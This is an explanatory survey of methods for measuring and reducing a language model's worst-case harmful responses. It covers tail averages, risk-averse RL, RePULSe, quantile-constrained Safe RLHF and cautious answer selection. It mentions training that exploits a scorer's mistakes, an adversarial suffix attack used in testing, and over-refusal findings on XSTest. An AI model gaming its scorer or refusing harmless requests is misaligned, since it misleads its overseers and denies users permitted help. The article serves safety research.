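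Ratings like these don't need a tail average. Averaging them would require a number for each category, and nobody knows whether an unsafe response is twice or 20 times as bad as a borderline one. First-order dominance uses only the order of the categories. If one model has no more responses than another that are at least as harmful as each category, and fewer for some category, it is safer under any numbers that rank the categories in the same order.

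### Comparing ways to select an answer

The same comparisons apply when the model stays fixed and only the method of choosing among its answers changes. In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) start with a set of candidate answers and a standard refusal. Their method estimates how much more helpful and how much riskier each candidate is than the refusal. It then finds the mix of candidates with the greatest expected helpfulness, subject to a cap on expected risk. Because the cap limits only the average risk, low-risk candidates can offset a riskier one.

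The paper compares its method with six others by scoring the selected answers with a reward model and plotting the score distributions for two Llama models. It describes the distributions as broadly similar, with a slightly thinner lower tail for one version of *Safety Game*. It gives no tail averages, so a reader can't tell how large the difference is. The benchmark has only about 200 questions, so the worst 5% would be about ten answers.

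A separate test with human labels shows much larger differences. For each of 440 harmful requests, every method chose from 16 responses that people had already labelled as complying or refusing. The table gives the expected share of choices that complied:

| Model that scored the responses | Safety Game | Best of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.1% | 27.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14.2% | 29.5% |
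| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 30.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 22.0% |

*Safety Game* was much safer with three models and much less safe with the other two. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh point out that the methods with the 0.9% rate mostly chose blunt, uninformative refusals. These failure rates are more informative than the plotted tails because they come from human labels and more than twice as many prompts, but they don't show how harmful the failures were.

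### What public benchmarks report

Of the public safety benchmarks in these comparisons, only *SHARP* reports a tail average. AIR-Bench and the cybersecurity tests that Zhou and colleagues ran give the percentage of safe responses. SORRY-Bench, which supplied the human labels in *Safety Game*, records whether each response complied. OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5 does report severity, but as the share of responses in each severity category.

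Some evaluators instead report results for the worst category of prompts, which can reveal a concentrated problem without severity scores. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Zhou and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini refused 7.2% of prompts overall but 36% of those asking for private details about fictional characters. If a benchmark already grades severity numerically, its publisher could also report the average of the worst scores without collecting new responses.

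## Following a model through safety training

During safety training, a model's mean score often levels off while its worst responses still have much room for improvement. An evaluator who tracks only the mean across successive versions of the model may conclude too early that training is finished.

### Why training stalls on rare failures

In standard reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of responses and a reward model scores them. The update then makes responses that score above a baseline, usually the average, more likely and the others less likely. Training therefore directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model writes it. Otherwise, as Zhao and colleagues point out, its probability falls only if other responses become more likely or if the model generalises from similar bad ones. Batches in the smaller of their two main experiments held 250 responses,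 so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in about one batch in 40.

A model with only two possible responses shows how quickly progress slows. If p is the probability of the bad response and is already small, standard training changes it at the rate

dp/dt ≈ −k × p²

where k depends on the learning rate and the gap between the two scores. One factor of p reflects how seldom the bad response appears in a batch. The other is there because each update shrinks p by a proportion of itself. Under this equation, each halving of p takes twice as long as the one before.

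Suppose the bad response scores −6 and the good one 2, and let one unit of time be what it takes to go from a 1% failure rate to 0.5%:

| Time | Failure rate | Mean | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.92 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.96 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.98 | 0 | −6 |
| 7 | 0.125% | 1.99 | 1 | −6 |
| 15 | 0.063% | 1.995 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 31 | 0.031% | 1.998 | 1.75 | −0.5 |

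From time 7 to time 31, the mean rises by less than 0.01, while the worst-0.1% average rises by 5.5. Early on, though, the worst-0.1% average doesn't change as the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.125%, because the worst 0.1% of responses are still all failures.

Real models share parameters across many responses, so they won't follow this curve exactly. But the toy experiment with the prompt "This man is a" followed the same pattern. Under standard training, the rate of swearing soon stopped falling, and the average reward didn't reveal this.

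### Training on the worst fraction of a batch

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the worst responses. Chaudhary and colleagues were the first to do this with language models, in 2024. At each step, their method sorts a batch of responses by score and updates the model only on the lowest-scoring fraction α.

Training uses the whole batch for a set number of steps, then gradually leaves out more of the best responses until it uses only the worst fraction α. For example, in a run of 200 steps with batches of 100 and α = 40%, it might use all 100 responses until step 30, 70 at step 110, and 40 from step 190 onwards. A model that trained only on its failures from the start might see too few good responses to learn what it should write instead. For the same reason, training starts with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

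Their "tail" is the set of hardest prompts, and the scores are averages over the responses to them:

| Task | Model | Standard training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J (6 billion) | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw online comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The two toxicity results are the most reliable, because the gaps are several times larger than the variation between the three training runs. On film reviews, GPT-2's runs varied so much (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51) that the gap could be due to chance. The GPT-J comparison comes from one run, which used only 70% of the training data. The toxicity "tail" included every prompt that scored 5 or less, so it may have covered a large share of the prompts.

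Risk-averse training did not lower the average score. In the plots for film reviews and Jigsaw, the risk-averse model scores higher than the standard one across the range of prompt difficulty, with the largest gains on the hardest prompts. Narrowing α from 40% to 20% even raised the average film-review score over 5,000 test prompts, from 1.57 to 1.76. But perplexity, which measures how improbable a fixed set of real text is under a model, got worse. Lower perplexity is better, and it was 47.4 after risk-averse training, compared with 44.3 after standard training. It also rose from 46.3 to 48.6 as α narrowed.

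In the training logs, however, the average return per batch fell below that of standard training as the method dropped more of the good responses, because the logs covered only the responses that remained. To follow such a run, an evaluator needs to score fresh responses to held-out prompts without filtering any out.

Sorting a batch can't help with failures that the batch doesn't contain. At α = 1%, a batch of 250 leaves two or three responses to train on, and if the model fails once in 10,000 tries, those will usually be harmless. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to tail-based reinforcement learning in general, which throws away most of what it samples.

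### Searching for failures with a second model

Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the failures. Each training step has four parts:

1. *Search.* The second model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. *Weight them.* Each response gets a weight that favours a low score and a high probability under the main model. The target is the main model's own distribution multiplied by e^(−b × score), where b sets how strongly to favour low scores.
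3. *Suppress them.* An update lowers the main model's probability of the heavily weighted responses, alongside a standard reinforcement learning update on responses that the main model wrote itself.
4. *Keep up.* The second model trains towards the same target, which shifts as the main model changes.

With b = 1, a response scoring −6 counts about 3,000 times as much as an equally probable one scoring 2. The second model's training objective also rewards it for covering many kinds of failure, since a model that kept repeating one kind would miss the others.

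Step 3 lowers the probability of every heavily weighted response. Zhao and colleagues first tried comparing each one with the average of the low-scoring group, as standard training does with an ordinary batch. This raised the probability of responses that were bad but not the worst, and the main model soon learned to write them. The usual formula for tail-based training avoids this problem by comparing each response with the quantile at α, so that no response in the tail becomes more likely.

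The two larger experiments used these settings:

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large | Skywork-Reward-V2 (1 billion parameters) |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Failure threshold | −5 | −7 |
| Tail average | worst 0.01% | worst 0.3% |
| Drift penalty, c | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

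Both used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, and tested on held-out prompts from the same sources. RePULSe samples from two models, so each step takes about twice as much compute. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the other methods four passes through the prompts and RePULSe two.

They plotted each version's average return (the score minus the drift penalty) against its failure rate. For each method, they then connected the versions that no other version of that method beat on both measures. In the larger experiment, RePULSe had a lower failure rate at the same return. In the smaller one, it did so only where failure rates were low. The other methods included ordinary training, training that exaggerated the penalty for low scores, and a version of RePULSe that looked for failures in the main model's own responses. The comparison with that last version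 is the most informative because it suggests that the second model's search accounts for some of the gain.

The tail average led to the same conclusions as the failure rate. This is weak confirmation, because the researchers had matched the cut-offs to the failure thresholds. The tail average added little information beyond the failure rate here, but both revealed differences that average return alone would have missed.

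RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of attacks on the models, though the researchers tested only ten prompts. They used an automated method to find a string of ten tokens that would draw out a bad response when added to a harmful prompt. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses scored below the failure threshold.

These are very small models writing very short responses, and RePULSe may not work as well on larger ones. A model that starts out with few failures gives the second model little to learn from. RePULSe's advantage also depends on training for long enough. With weaker drift penalties, where training takes longer to settle, RePULSe after two passes was far behind the other methods after four passes. A capable second model would be dangerous if it leaked, because its purpose is to write harmful responses.

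### Constraints on the distribution of scores

Other researchers keep the ordinary sampling and change the goal of training. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) let the developer specify an improvement at any quantile of the scores, or at quantiles of several kinds of score at once. Their method, Quantile-Guided Alignment, enforces these targets by adding a term to the reward. They report significantly better quality in the targeted tails on conversation and code-generation tasks, with overall performance maintained. A target at the 1% quantile does not limit how bad the responses below it may be, though a developer could set further targets there.

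*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's whole distribution of harm scores with its distribution before safety training. It builds on Safe RLHF, an established method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness with a cap on average harm. The new version replaces that cap with a requirement that the weighted sum of the model's improvements at each quantile reach a set amount. The weights can be equal across quantiles, or placed entirely on the worst fraction to target the tail average.

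Chittepu and colleagues describe this as a stochastic dominance constraint, but it is looser because it counts improvements and ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. With equal weights and a required total of 10, a model could improve by 11 points over the best 99% of responses, get 100 points worse over the remaining 1%, and still pass. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse, which they expect to be roughly true by the end of training.

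The researchers tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, with three training runs each. The version that targeted the tail average shows most clearly how results on the tail and the mean can differ. Compared with the starting model, it improved the tail average about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did, but improved the mean about 8% less. It also produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, 97% against 93%, but received lower helpfulness scores. The version that targeted a single quantile did not clearly beat Safe RLHF even at that quantile, and it was much worse on the mean.

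Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the model worse. At each step, their method checks whether the ordinary update would move the model too quickly towards breaking the limit. If so, it uses the safety examples on which the model has worsened to make the smallest correction that keeps the model within the limit. The check roughly doubles the time per step.

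They tested it on three open models with four to nine billion parameters. In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, and a separate classifier judged the responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B on school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35% | 17% |
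| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 36% | 27% |

The method prevented almost all of the rise in harm but also most of the gain in mathematics. Two other defences kept harm about as low and left accuracy near 14%.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B show a risk of tracking only the failure rate. Across the three tasks, the share of harmful responses stayed between 54% and 55%, the same as before fine-tuning, but the classifier's 90th-percentile harm probability rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. The rise is not much larger than the variation between runs, and a higher probability of harm isn't the same as more severe harm, but the probability rose on all three tasks.

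One possible reason is that the limit applies to the probability of stored safe responses, not to anything the model writes during training. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses as a next step.

### Selecting safer responses without training

A developer can also leave the model alone and choose more cautiously among its responses. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidates for each prompt and collect several ratings of each, from different people or from a reward model applied to reworded copies of the response. The common rule, best-of-K, picks the candidate with the highest mean rating. DARC instead picks the one with the highest value of

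V = −(1/b) × log[mean of e^(−b × rating)]

which counts low ratings more heavily. With b = 1, ratings of 8, 8 and 8 give a value of 8, while 10, 10 and 4 have the same mean but a value of only 5.1. A variant called DARC-ε takes all the candidates whose values are close to the best and returns the one on which the ratings vary least.

The human ratings come from people who had no part in the selection. The tail average here covers the worst 10% of prompts:

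| Method | Mean human rating | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 |
| Best-of-K, after robust preference training | 8.17 | 7.20 |
| DARC-ε, after robust preference training | 8.15 | 7.60 |

The mean and the tail both improved for the original model. After the extra training, DARC-ε raised the tail by 0.40 and lowered the mean by 0.02. Most of its benefit came on prompts where raters disagreed. On the 20% of prompts where raters disagreed least, the mean rose by 0.13, and four-fifths of the comparisons with best-of-K were ties.

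Across two models and two sets of prompts, DARC-ε's mean score from the reward model was 2% to 3% below that of best-of-K, while the variation under rewording fell by 16% to 25%. Some loss on this measure is almost inevitable, because best-of-K picks the candidate with the highest mean score and no other rule can beat it on the same candidates and scores. New human ratings of the responses showed no loss in average quality.

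These ratings measure general satisfaction, not safety. The results show that choosing more cautiously can improve the worst outcomes, but DARC would have no safe response to choose if every candidate complied with a harmful request.

### Does a better tail cost average performance?

Zhao and colleagues argue that, with a drift penalty, some cost is unavoidable once training is close to the best possible average return. The policy with the highest return gives each response a probability proportional to

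(probability under the original model) × e^(score/c)

The policy with the highest return gives a nonzero probability to every response that the original model could write, so even this policy sometimes fails. Any model that fails less often is a different policy and so has a lower return.

The argument proves that there is a cost but not that it is large. Their formula for the average return of any policy allows a calculation:

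average return = best possible return − c × (divergence from the best policy)

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose 1% of the original model's responses are failures that score −6, the rest score 2, and c is 2. The best policy then fails about 0.02% of the time. Removing the remaining failures and sharing their probability among the other responses would lower the average return by only about 0.0004.

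When failures are this rare, a noticeable loss of average performance must have another cause. The most likely one is that updates meant to suppress bad responses also change harmless ones, because the same parameters produce both. Zhao and colleagues found that putting too much weight on suppression lowered the average return. In their toy experiment, though, suppressing bad words without a drift penalty did not measurably lower average performance, and the results were essentially the same with c at 0.1 or 1. They raised c to 10 to make the difference visible.

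Several results that seem to avoid the trade-off are consistent with the argument. Chaudhary and colleagues improved the average score, but the argument concerns the score minus the drift penalty, and their model's higher perplexity suggests that it had drifted further. A model that is still far from the best possible return can also improve on both measures at once. Four of the weightings that Chittepu and colleagues tried improved their targeted measure compared with Safe RLHF without clearly worsening the mean. DARC doesn't change the model at all, so the drift penalty doesn't apply.

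The larger losses were in helpfulness and task performance. The tail-focused version of Safe RLHF produced a less helpful model, and models learned much less mathematics under constrained fine-tuning. A developer following a training run should therefore track usefulness as well as the mean safety score, because the score may rise while the model becomes less useful.

### Testing with a different scorer and cut-off

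Training can exploit a scorer's mistakes, so a training method should be tested with a scorer it didn't use. The gains of Chittepu and colleagues' tail-focused version shrank when the scorer changed. The figures of 97% and 93% safe responses come from the harm scorer used in training. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two models' responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. It judged the tail-focused version less harmful 29% of the time and Safe RLHF less harmful 25% of the time, and it rated the rest as ties. The gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Another version, which gave more weight to worse quantiles without ignoring the others, did better, with 30% wins and 21% losses.

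HarmBench also differs from the training prompts, so the scorer may not explain the whole change. The judge recorded only which response was less harmful, not by how much, so the test could have missed a real improvement in the worst responses. A better check would be to have an independent scorer grade severity and then compare the tail averages. Zhao and colleagues likewise used the same reward model to train each model and to count its failures, though they read samples to set the threshold.

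The same caution applies to α. Chittepu and colleagues evaluated each version with the weighting it had trained on, which favours that version, and two of the seven still did not beat Safe RLHF. An evaluator should report the mean and the scores at several cut-offs for every method, including cut-offs that no method trained on, because two models can score alike at one cut-off and very differently at another.

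The best threshold for training may differ from the one that matters in the evaluation. In preliminary tests of a simpler method, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward of every response scoring below a threshold. A threshold of −3 reduced the number of responses scoring below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did. They suspect the model generalised from the milder failures, which it wrote more often.

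An evaluator who tests many versions of a model during training also has to allow for luck. In the earlier example with 10,000 responses, the worst-1% average had a standard error of 0.21. If 20 successive versions were equally safe and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.4 above that version's true value on average. Once the developer has picked a version, the evaluator should measure its tail average again on new prompts.
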